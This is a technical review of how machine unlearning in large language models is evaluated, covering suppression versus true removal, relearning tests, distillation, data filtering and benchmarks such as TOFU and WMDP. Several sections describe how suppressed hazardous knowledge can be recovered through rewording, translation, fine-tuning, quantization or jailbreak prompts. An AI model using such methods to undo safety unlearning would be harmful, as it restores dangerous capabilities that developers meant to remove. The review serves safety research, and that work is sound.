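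*Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning as retrain-equivalent when the range of models it can produce is within a set tolerance, under a chosen distance measure, of the range that retraining without the forget set can produce. The definition compares ranges of models because training is partly random.

Suppose a model that knows the WHO's founding date is trained to reply "I don't know" to every question about the WHO. Its forget accuracy is zero, so it achieves suppression. But the weights still contain 1948, and they would contain 1949 if the WHO had been founded that year instead. If both dates were equally likely beforehand, the weights carry one bit of information about the answer, so removal has failed. Retrain-equivalence has probably failed too, because a model that had never seen the date would be more likely to guess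 a year than to refuse.

The other two targets can also come apart, as these extreme cases show.

| Model | Suppression | Removal | Retrain-equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses all questions about the WHO | yes | no | no |
| Has had all its weights replaced with random numbers | yes | yes | no |
| Was retrained without one article that gives the date, but with others that give it | no | no | yes |

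A very low forget accuracy can be evidence that the information was not removed. On a long list of two-option questions, a model without the information would get about half right, so one that got every question wrong would have to still contain the information in some form.

To test whether models retained knowledge that their outputs didn't show, Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of models unlearned with RMU. They found accuracy only slightly above chance and took this as a sign that the knowledge was not merely masked. Deeb and Roger object that a probe can detect information in the activations but may miss information in the weights. RMU scrambles the activations on hazardous text, so a probe would do badly there even if the weights still held the facts.

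### Small changes to the questions

The simplest way to test whether a method only suppresses knowledge is to change the questions slightly. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated models with separate forget and retain questions. Because real users may mix the two, the researchers tried changes to the questions that an ordinary user might make without trying to attack the model.

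In one test on TOFU, each prompt combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author. For one pair, a model retrained without the forgotten author got that author's name wrong and the retained author's name right, as it should. A model trained to refuse questions about forgotten authors declined to answer either question. Another method, ECO, uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten authors and then corrupts the input. The classifier missed the forgotten author in this pair, and the model answered both questions correctly. Over the whole test, both methods did much worse on retained authors when the questions came in pairs. Gradient ascent was more stable, although it started from a lower score.

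For WMDP, Thaker and colleagues changed only the retain questions. They replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the biology forget set, and left out questions where it might have been a correct answer. The original model generally did slightly better on the changed questions, since the new option was easy to rule out. After RMU, accuracy dropped by nearly 30% on college biology and by 28% across MMLU, to almost chance level. Adding a form of training intended to make RMU more robust made the drop even larger.

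*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) found that RMU is very sensitive to keywords. Once a hazardous term appears in a prompt, RMU distorts the model's activations on every later token. The usual MMLU score had not revealed this damage because few MMLU questions contain such terms.

Thaker and colleagues also built a filter that is effectively a null baseline for removal. It searched each TOFU question and answer for the full names of the forgotten authors and replaced the answer with a refusal if it found one. The filter blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions and left every retained answer intact, without changing the model's weights. Forget and retain accuracy on TOFU therefore cannot distinguish removal from suppression. The result doesn't show that the filter passes TOFU's own test, because the truth ratio is undefined for a filter.

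A similar baseline for WMDP was a classifier that recognised forget questions. The table compares it with RMU on Zephyr-7B. The classifier's scores are for questions held out from its training, while the other two rows cover the full set.

| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | All of MMLU | MMLU virology |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 52.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 | 25.9 |
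| Classifier | 31.7 | 39.8 | 54.1 | 49.4 |

The classifier matched RMU on biology but was much worse on cybersecurity. It also had to be trained on other benchmark questions, because training on the WMDP forget texts left it no better than chance. The last column shows that an average can hide damage to individual subjects. RMU reduced accuracy on virology, one of the subjects the model was supposed to retain, to chance level, while the overall MMLU score fell by only one point.

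Classifiers can also learn quirks of the test. ECO's classifier separated WMDP from MMLU questions perfectly, but it relied on an introductory line that the testing software adds to each question. That line often contained the word "college" for MMLU but never for WMDP. Without the line, the classifier was right only 37% of the time.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, reworded or translated the questions used to test forgetting, or put five answered questions on an unrelated subject before them. Accuracy usually rose, in two cases more than ten-fold. These ratios exaggerate the effect because the models originally scored below 20%, which is worse than guessing, and often had not answered at all. Some increases only brought accuracy back to about chance level, which may just mean that the models had started answering. Others reached nearly 40%, well above chance,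 so some of the knowledge was still there. These were the best results from many kinds of prompt, so a typical rewording would recover less.

Even TOFU's comparison with a reference model depends on how the questions are asked. Lizzo and Heck used a multilingual version of TOFU to test a Llama 3 model after unlearning in English. The model passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) found only 2.95% leakage from plainly translated questions, but strategic prompting recovered most of the targeted facts, even from models with a forget quality above 0.91.

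### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No argue that researchers should reserve "machine unlearning" for retrain-equivalence. They write that most evaluations count a model's failure to produce the reference answer as success. A method built to block answers then optimises what the benchmark counts, and "better unlearning" comes to mean more reliable suppression. They note that some later papers use TOFU's questions without its reference model, the part of the benchmark that tested for more than suppression.

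Training data can teach a model a skill as well as facts. Suppose a company trains a model on another company's worked solutions to maths problems without permission, and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model could refuse to answer every one of those problems and still be better at maths because it was trained on the solutions. A forget set made of the original problems would not detect this, but comparing the model's performance on new problems with that of a model retrained without the solutions would.

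The main reply is that it is often enough for a model not to answer. If a company hosts a model and users see only its outputs, what matters is whether they can get the information out. Li and colleagues chose question accuracy for WMDP partly for this reason, though they acknowledge that it cannot show that the knowledge is gone. In that case a filter is a legitimate solution, and Thaker and colleagues accept that filters may work better in practice than changing the weights. Yoon, Jun and No agree that suppression is a valuable and often sufficient goal, but they want papers to call it suppression. They would also accept labels such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning" if each label determines what evidence a paper must give.

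The argument that suppressing knowledge is enough is convincing for hosted models, although the suppression still has to work when prompts are reworded or translated. The argument is much weaker if a developer releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, because further training can bring the knowledge back.

Retrain-equivalence suits someone who wants a company to delete their records, because it requires the model that would have existed without them. It can be too weak for hazardous knowledge. A model retrained without one collection of virology papers might learn the same facts from textbooks, and it would then meet the standard but be just as dangerous. For a model with public weights, removing the knowledge itself is closer to what a developer needs, and forget accuracy cannot establish that it has been removed.

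## Relearning tests and the knowledge they recovered

In a relearning test, researchers briefly train an unlearned model and then retest it on the material it was meant to forget. If it answers correctly, the knowledge may have been in the weights all along, or the model may have learned it from scratch during the new training. The test is useful only if researchers can tell these two cases apart.

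### Hidden knowledge and retaught knowledge

The simplest relearning test retrains the model on the forgotten material and counts the training steps until its old accuracy returns. Deeb and Roger object that nobody can interpret the count without a baseline. If the answers return after 100 steps, a model that never knew them might also have learned them in 100 steps, or it might have needed 10,000. Retraining on related material has the same problem if the material contains some of the answers. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, point out that an earlier study retrained a model on the first three Harry Potter books, which directly answer some of the study's test questions, such as who Harry's friends are.

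Retraining can teach a model material it never knew, so recovery alone doesn't show that a model had kept the knowledge after unlearning. One way to check is to give the same retraining to a model that never learned the material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a model treated with the unlearning method RMU with one whose training data had excluded the material from the start. Both then trained on the excluded material until they predicted it as well as an ordinary model. The RMU model needed at most 50 steps and the other needed 350, which suggests that the RMU model had kept much of the knowledge.

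*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of models that store networks of linked facts, subtracts the reference model's improvement:

leakage = (unlearned model's score after retraining − its score before) − (reference model's score after retraining − its score before)

Suppose retraining raises the unlearned model's score from 30% to 60% and the reference model's from 28% to 36%. The leakage is the difference between their gains, 30 − 8, or 22 points. Subtracting the reference model's gain matters because that model can infer some deleted facts from the remaining ones. For example, deleting the fact that someone was born in France achieves little if the data still include the fact that they were born in Lyon.

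### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Making a reference model that never saw certain facts from a language model's original training would require a new training run without those facts, which is far too expensive. Deeb and Roger instead chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another. For instance, knowing that Juan Carlos I became king in 1975 does not help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980.

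In one relearning test, researchers split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and applied unlearning to both. They then retrained the model on T alone and tested it on V. If unlearning had only given the model a general tendency to withhold such facts, retraining on T should weaken that tendency for V as well. T cannot teach the facts in V, so above-chance accuracy on V must come from knowledge that remained in the weights.

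| Dataset | Facts | How the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Original training |
| MMLU | Academic questions, grouped into categories that share little information | Original training |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, without near-duplicates | Original training |
| Random Birthdays | Invented names and birth years | Fine-tuning |

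Each dataset had five parts of 157 questions. Four parts formed T and the fifth formed V, and the researchers repeated the test with a different part as V. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and tried three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU, and training on wrong answers, such as a statement that Juan Carlos became king in 1978. They set the strength of each method so that retain accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by blocking one format.

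They summarised the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T / original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining. If the unlearned model scores 72% and the original model 80%, the recovery rate is 90%. The original model is retrained too because practice with the question format might also raise its score. For facts learned in original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method.

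This ratio somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because random guessing still gets 25% of four-option questions right. In the example, subtracting 25 points from both scores gives 47/55, or 85%. The difference is larger when the original model is less accurate. If it scores 50%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 44% after relearning, so only 76% of the accuracy above chance has returned. Even at 76%, most of the knowledge would have survived unlearning.

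Some later papers, such as *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), instead subtract the accuracy before retraining from the accuracy after it. This can favor a method that forgot less before retraining. If two unlearned models both reach 72% after retraining, one from 30% and the other from 60%, the differences are 42 and 12 points, so the second model looks better because it started higher. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing methods at equal forget accuracy.

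The limit on how much unlearning could damage retained knowledge does not explain the high recovery rates. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until retain accuracy fell to 25%, forget accuracy was still high after retraining.

They also tested whether retraining could recover knowledge they knew was present. They taught a model invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the first half still held the birthdays. The model also had to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays, which should have forced it to hide individual facts instead of the whole topic. Unlearning lowered forget accuracy to 35%, while retain accuracy was 82%. Retraining on T then raised forget accuracy to 83%.

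A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one because, as Deeb and Roger acknowledge, a method might hide each fact in a different part of the network. Retraining on some facts (T) might then not reveal the others (V). Their test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, because practising one part of a skill helps with the rest. Even among facts, independence is hard to ensure. Their automatic filter for WMDP-Deduped kept only 785 of 3,260 questions, and most of those it removed were not duplicates.

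### Why invented facts gave a rosier picture

The invented birthdays were an exception to these high recovery rates, since retraining restored most of them only when the model had been unlearned with RMU. An earlier version of the paper had reported that retraining recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery disappeared for the other two methods. It isn't obvious why a few duplicates mattered so much, but the correction shows how sensitive such tests can be to small faults in the data.

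In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found support for Deeb and Roger's suspicion that fine-tuned facts are easier to remove. They used two models that take both images and text, and fine-tuned them on invented identities and landmarks. When they applied the same unlearning settings to this material and to real faces and landmarks, accuracy on the invented material dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the real material declined much more slowly.

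Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the difference. For fine-tuned facts, a perfect solution always exists, because restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes the facts without losing any earlier knowledge. For facts from original training, they prove that sufficient forgetting must harm other knowledge, under certain assumptions about how the facts and that knowledge are connected. A method can still fail to find a perfect solution that exists, as RMU apparently did for the birthdays.

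*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, notes that fine-tuned models tend to lose knowledge when they train on something else. TOFU and MUSE both teach their material by fine-tuning, so some of the drop in forget accuracy on these benchmarks may be ordinary forgetting rather than an effect of the unlearning method.

A good score on invented facts is weak evidence that a method would remove hazardous knowledge learned in original training. A bad score is more informative, because a method that cannot remove recently added facts will probably do no better on older ones. A major advantage of invented facts is that researchers can easily obtain a reference model that never saw them. Tests on real facts are more realistic but usually lack such a model. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, suggest treating the two as different problems. They class TOFU as closer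 to "untraining", which removes the influence of particular examples, and WMDP as unlearning, which removes a broader concept or ability.

### When retraining teaches the test

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that some relearning tests teach the model the answers. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions about its invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions improved significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of the authors to recover. The questions apparently share patterns that help a model guess. Relearning tests on TOFU therefore need a comparison with a model that had no knowledge of the authors before fine-tuning.

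This objection is weaker against Deeb and Roger's experiment. Their never-trained model gained at most about 6 points over guessing, and that was the best result from several training settings, so part of the gain was probably luck. They could not run the same check for facts learned in original training, but patterns shared between questions would have to be very strong to restore at least 88% of a model's original accuracy on dates and technical details.

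Tests that teach a model little or nothing also provide evidence of hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues cite a result from *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, in which brief training on a handful of retained examples raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. So few examples could hardly have taught the answers to more than a thousand questions. Ataee and Triantafillou mention even clearer evidence from 2025, when quantization restored forgotten knowledge. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, so it adds no information about the answers.

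Feng and colleagues also found that recovery depended on how they scored the answers. When they took the most probable letter from A to D, retraining returned unlearned models to about their original accuracy on WMDP biology. When they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, accuracy recovered less, particularly after negative preference optimization, a method that penalises the model for assigning high probability to text in the forget set. Hu and colleagues likewise found that an RMU model recovered on multiple-choice questions but not on completing sentences. The letter scores are still evidence of hidden knowledge, because a model needs information to pick the right letters on questions it can't guess, but they don't show that the model could write out the answers for a user.

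### Recovery from loosely related text

Hu and colleagues retrained unlearned models on text that was related to the forgotten material but left out the answers. In one experiment, they made a model forget ten TOFU authors and tested it on one book by each. The retraining text never mentioned those books, and the researchers checked that it was not enough to infer their titles. For one author, the original model named *Le Petit Sultan*, the unlearned model invented another title, and the retrained model named *Le Petit Sultan* again. Retraining recovered more than 70% of the titles after brief unlearning, but longer unlearning made recovery harder. Retraining for more than 40 steps also reduced recovery, which would be surprising if the retraining were teaching the titles.

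Hu and colleagues explain the effect with an experiment. They trained a model on lists of names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it forget the lists. When they retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it began to produce "Mark" as the next name. Most unlearning methods lower the probability of every word in the forgotten text but may leave the association between two words intact.

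| Times the pair occurred in the original lists | Outputs with the pair after 17 retraining steps |
|---:|---:|
| 7 | 100% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 1 | 0% |

All the models got the same kind of retraining, but only those with a well-established association recovered the pair. This is strong evidence that the retraining revealed something those models had already learned. In a related test, retraining on gibberish produced the pair 9% of the time, compared with 0% without retraining, so just disturbing the weights can weaken suppression a little.

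For WMDP, Hu and colleagues retrained the unlearned model on general public information that did not directly answer any test question. GPT-4 rated the answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Its average fell to 1.67 after unlearning with gradient ascent and rose to 5.2 after retraining. This result is harder to interpret than the one for book titles because the unlearned model often wrote broken text, so part of the increase may reflect better fluency. Background information can also help a model reason its way to an answer.

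Hu and colleagues concluded that retraining works better when the text is related to the forgotten material. A later benchmark, BLUR, reached the same conclusion, but it trained once through each set of texts, and the sets differed in size, so some models trained for more steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well. But that test measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so some of the apparent recovery may have come from the model writing normal sentences again.

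Their TOFU experiment used a stricter score that counted only the author's exact full name. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about other facts in the forgotten authors' lives did not bring the names back, but retraining on name questions about different authors did. A researcher who had tried only the first kind of retraining would have concluded that the names were gone. By contrast, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that retraining on data from the forgotten subject undid unlearning more than training on other subjects. One would expect this result whether the retraining revealed old knowledge or taught it again.

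### Image classifiers and a model retrained from scratch

Most language-model tests lack a reference model trained without the forgotten data, but small image classifiers make it possible to include one. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and then made them forget 500 of the 50,000 training images. For comparison, they trained another network from scratch without those 500.

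A network can correctly label a typical photograph of an airplane that it has never seen, so high accuracy on such images does not show whether it remembers them. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore focused on unusual images. The network that had never seen these images labelled slightly under half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods reduced accuracy to a similar level.

The researchers then trained all the networks further on the retained images only. For several unlearned networks, accuracy on the forgotten images rose from about 50% to nearly 100%. The network trained from scratch stayed at about 50%, so the unlearned networks could not have learned the right labels from the retained images. Accuracy also rose to nearly 100% for many methods when the forgotten images came from all ten categories. This result matters because in another version all the forgotten images were airplanes,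 and an unlearned network might have improved there by calling more images airplanes.

Recovery was only somewhat weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retained images with images that the networks had never trained on. Some methods that push weights towards zero during unlearning were more resistant to relearning. It is uncertain how far the results apply to language models, since remembering the label of an odd photograph differs from knowing a fact that appears in many texts.

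### Collapses that reverse and collapses that don't

Relearning can also distinguish between models that look equally damaged. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) classify forgetting by whether the model also loses abilities it was meant to keep, and whether retraining restores what it forgot. In one experiment, they applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, an open language model, for 100 consecutive requests to remove scientific abstracts and computer code. Before unlearning, the model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

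| Learning rate for unlearning | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.000003 | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

All three unlearned models performed very badly, but retraining restored only two of them. Low accuracy could therefore mean either that an ability was temporarily blocked or that the model was permanently damaged.

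Xu and colleagues retrained the model on the forget set itself, so the forget-set results alone can't show that it had kept specific knowledge. In two cases the retrained model did slightly better than the original, which suggests that the retraining taught it something. The retain-set results are more convincing, because accuracy rose from 14.4% to 65.2% without retraining on those texts. Gradient ascent had probably stopped the model from using its general ability to predict such text, without removing that ability.

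Xu and colleagues also found what they call a "seemingly irreversible" case in which the model did not completely collapse. A method that changes only the most influential weights lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and retraining on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Retain accuracy still fell considerably, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The test was also mild, because the retraining used none of the forget set. In their main experiments, retraining on 10% of that set restored performance.

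### Whether recovery matters for a closed model

Suppressing knowledge may be enough for a closed model that users cannot retrain, and Deeb and Roger accept that removing it is more than safety strictly requires. They still argue for testing removal because resistance to prompts is hard to measure. RMU, for example, withstood many automated attempts to extract knowledge, but people later succeeded with prompts they wrote by hand. Nobody can try every prompt, but a relearning test checks directly for knowledge that a new prompt might reach. However, the test may reject a model whose hidden knowledge no user could ever obtain.

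Customers can also fine-tune some closed models through an online service. Yoon and colleagues point out that a company could reject training data about a forgotten subject but would find it harder to spot harmless questions with the same form as that data. A separate filter on the model's inputs or outputs could still block the recovered answers, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that relearning alone might not get past such a filter.

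A company may even reverse the unlearning by accident. Developers often fine-tune or quantize a model before release, and Siddiqui and colleagues' networks recovered forgotten labels when trained further on ordinary retained images. A forget score measured before such changes may no longer apply to the released model, so a company that relies on suppression should at least repeat the test on the final version.

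## Resistance to relearning as a new metric

After researchers showed that brief retraining could undo most unlearning, they began designing methods to withstand it. Low accuracy after retraining is better evidence of removal than low accuracy before it. But it is still a proxy metric, and a model can score well on it without having lost the knowledge.

### Copying an unlearned model into a new network

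Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether a model that behaves perfectly after unlearning has lost the underlying knowledge. They trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and a reference model on the English text alone. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-token probabilities as the reference model in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the reference model. A model can therefore match the outputs of one that never learned something and still contain that knowledge.

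Distillation means training one network to imitate another's outputs. After imitating the same reference model, a network with random starting weights learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. The new network had copied the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest unlearning first and then distilling the model into a new network. This slowed relearning with all three unlearning methods they tried.

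Distilling into a completely new network is expensive, so their method UNDO starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

A larger α erases more of the old network, and β sets the size of the noise. Distillation then repairs the copy until it regains at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on retained tasks, or has seen all the pretraining data once. Robustness is

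(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_reference − P_unlearned)

where P is performance on the forgotten task after retraining. If the unlearned model returns to 80%, the reference model reaches 20% and the UNDO model reaches 35%, robustness is 45/60, or 0.75.

At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The compute saving is probably smaller, because Lee and colleagues counted training steps, and each distillation step also requires running the unlearned model.

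The results were weaker on WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods balanced lasting forgetting and retained ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

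### Leaving the material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list. A classifier can then decide which flagged documents to remove, but the strictest version removed all of them, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

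The filtered models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 550 billion tokens. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of threat-related text, more than ten times as much retraining as the best post-training methods withstood. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is stronger evidence than slow relearning alone, because the models had little opportunity to learn the material originally. An attacker might still be able to teach it to them with more text, since 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the amount used in the original training. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that appeared in their prompts, for example from a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood an attack that combined such information with fine-tuning. Filtering also can't repair a model that has already been trained.

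### Unlearning along minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* offers an explanation for why suppressed knowledge returns so easily. The researchers measured the directions in which a model's activations vary most on the forget set, and called these the dominant components. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes activations along these directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change. Under simplifying assumptions, the share reversed after T steps is about

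1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.05 for a dominant component, retraining reverses about 99% of the change in 100 steps. For a minor component with a hundredth of the variance, it reverses only 5%.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so training acts mainly on the minor components. They tested it as Deeb and Roger had done, by retraining the model on some facts and measuring its accuracy on others. The table shows percent accuracy on the held-out facts, where guessing gives 25%. CIR, an earlier technique, filters common directions out of the weight updates. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that disrupts the outputs of small networks inside the model.

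| Data | Method | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU + MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Cybersecurity | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Biology | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 |

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* does not always compare methods at the same forget accuracy in its main results. On cybersecurity, retraining raised the score by 17.0 points with the stronger method alone and by 5.7 points with MCU added. Only about half of that improvement came from a lower score after retraining, and the rest came from a higher score before it.

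The biology comparison is fairer because the starting scores nearly match. MCU lowered accuracy after retraining by 3.3 points, to just above chance. The starting scores for RMU on cybersecurity also match, but MCU lowered accuracy after retraining by only 0.7 points, while MMLU accuracy fell from 52.8% to 49.3%. MCU helped RMU more on historical dates, where accuracy after retraining fell from 64.3% to 54.9%.

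A control experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers removed the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones, the stronger method returned to 37.6% on cybersecurity, about the same as without MCU.

### Collapse mistaken for robustness

Ataee and Triantafillou took versions of Llama-3.1-8B unlearned with different methods and briefly retrained each in the same way, with five passes through 50 documents from the forget set. The table shows some of the results in percent. The last column averages the points regained on WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions.

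| Method | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained | General knowledge, unlearned | Points regained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 | 27.4 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 5.9 |
| ATU | 69.8 | 70.5 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 0.0 |

The original model scored 69.8% on biology and 65.7% on general knowledge. Gradient ascent had reduced the model to chance accuracy on every subject, yet it would rank as the most robust method here if judged only by points regained. RMU would rank as the least robust. ATU had hardly changed the model. DPO had removed few points, so the model had few to regain, and retraining still restored its full biology score.

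Gradient ascent can also score near zero for opposite reasons. Llama did because it had collapsed, while another model, Qwen3-32B, did because it had not forgotten anything. After gradient ascent, Qwen's accuracy on biology was 82.8%, slightly above its original score, and retraining added almost nothing.

Ataee and Triantafillou's framework, TRIAGE, distinguishes these cases by measuring how sensitive the loss is to each weight. For a collection of texts, the sensitivity of weight θᵢ is

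Fᵢ = average of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

The framework compares the full list of sensitivities before and after unlearning:

shift = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

It calculates this shift for the forget texts, for related texts that the model should still handle, and for general text from Wikipedia.

| Method | Forget texts | Related texts | General text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
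| ATU | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.21% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17% | 6.86% | 15.26% |

TRIAGE classes a model as unchanged if all three shifts are below 1.5%. It classes the damage as global if the general shift exceeds 1% and is at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two. For gradient ascent, the general shift is 2.2 times the larger of the other two (15.26/6.86), so its resistance to relearning is classed as the result of collapse. For RMU, the ratio is 0.03. RMU had changed the model mainly on the intended subject, and the knowledge came back.

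A general-knowledge test would also have exposed the collapse, since the model scored 26.8% where guessing gives 25%. The shift in sensitivity is a useful second check, but it doesn't show whether knowledge is gone. On this model, RMU was the only method in the framework's most favourable class, yet retraining restored nearly all of the model's biology accuracy.

Collapse does not reliably prevent relearning. After gradient ascent, Zephyr-7B was also close to guessing on general questions, but the same retraining restored 16.5 points on the forgotten subjects. Xu and colleagues had also found that some collapses can be reversed. Ataee and Triantafillou tested only one amount of retraining and acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more.

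### Slower relearning without removal

A method can also make fine-tuning slower while leaving the knowledge intact. For example, a network might store an answer behind a gate that multiplies the answer's signal by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). At g = −2 the gate passes 12% of the signal, and at g = −10 it passes 0.005%. The stored answer is the same in both cases, but the slope of the gate is about 2,300 times smaller at −10, so ordinary gradient descent starts to reopen it about 2,300 times more slowly. The network with g = −10 would look far more robust in a short relearning test, although an attacker could use a much higher learning rate or edit the gate directly.

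The formula behind MCU allows for the same possibility. In the example above, a minor component with a hundredth of the variance would also recover by 99%, but after 10,000 steps instead of 100. MCU would do more than delay recovery if, as the researchers separately argue, minor components encode details specific to individual examples that no amount of retraining on other examples can reconstruct.

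Lee and colleagues compared unlearning methods after 40 and 500 steps of retraining. One method, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains the model towards weights where small changes have little effect on the outputs, which should make the first steps of fine-tuning less effective. This method and another designed for robustness deteriorated significantly under the longer retraining. UNDO remained more robust at both lengths.

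### High benchmark scores that retraining reverses

A method can lead on standard benchmarks and still fail to withstand retraining. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) trains a model to be uncertain about each token of the forgotten text, and stops once the model's uncertainty reaches 70% of the maximum. It scores models on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, by the harmonic mean of retained ability, 1 minus the probability of the forgotten answers, and 1 minus the word overlap with those answers. This table shows results for forgetting 1% of the questions.

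| Model | Retained ability | Probability of forgotten answers | Word overlap | Combined score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never trained on the forgotten authors | 0.597 | 0.166 | 0.414 | 0.655 |
| BLADE | 0.599 | 0.002 | 0.038 | 0.808 |

BLADE scores higher than the never-trained model because the combined score rewards making the forgotten answers even less likely than they are for that model. BLADE sometimes does this by producing meaningless strings of tokens, which suppresses the answers strongly but is further from how a model retrained without the forgotten authors would behave.

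BLADE also resisted two jailbreak prompts, which extracted the answers to only 2–3% of questions. This resistance matters for a closed model. But after one pass of retraining on the forgotten answers, BLADE's combined score fell by an average of 69% across two model sizes and three forget sets, which would take a score of 0.808 to about 0.25. The score of PDU, its strongest competitor on TOFU, fell by 61%.

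Toufikuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. However, the retraining data contained the answers, so without a comparison model that was never trained on them, part of the fall may reflect new learning. Each figure also comes from a single random seed, so the difference between 69% and 61% is weak evidence that PDU is more robust.

### What a convincing result would report

The invented accuracies below illustrate why researchers need to test several amounts of retraining and include a reference model that was never trained on the removed data. The test has four options per question, and the original model scored 60%.

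| Model | No retraining | 50 steps | 500 steps | 5,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never trained on the material | 25 | 26 | 35 | 50 |
| Knowledge suppressed | 25 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Knowledge suppressed, fine-tuning slowed | 25 | 26 | 50 | 60 |
| Collapsed | 25 | 25 | 25 | 27 |

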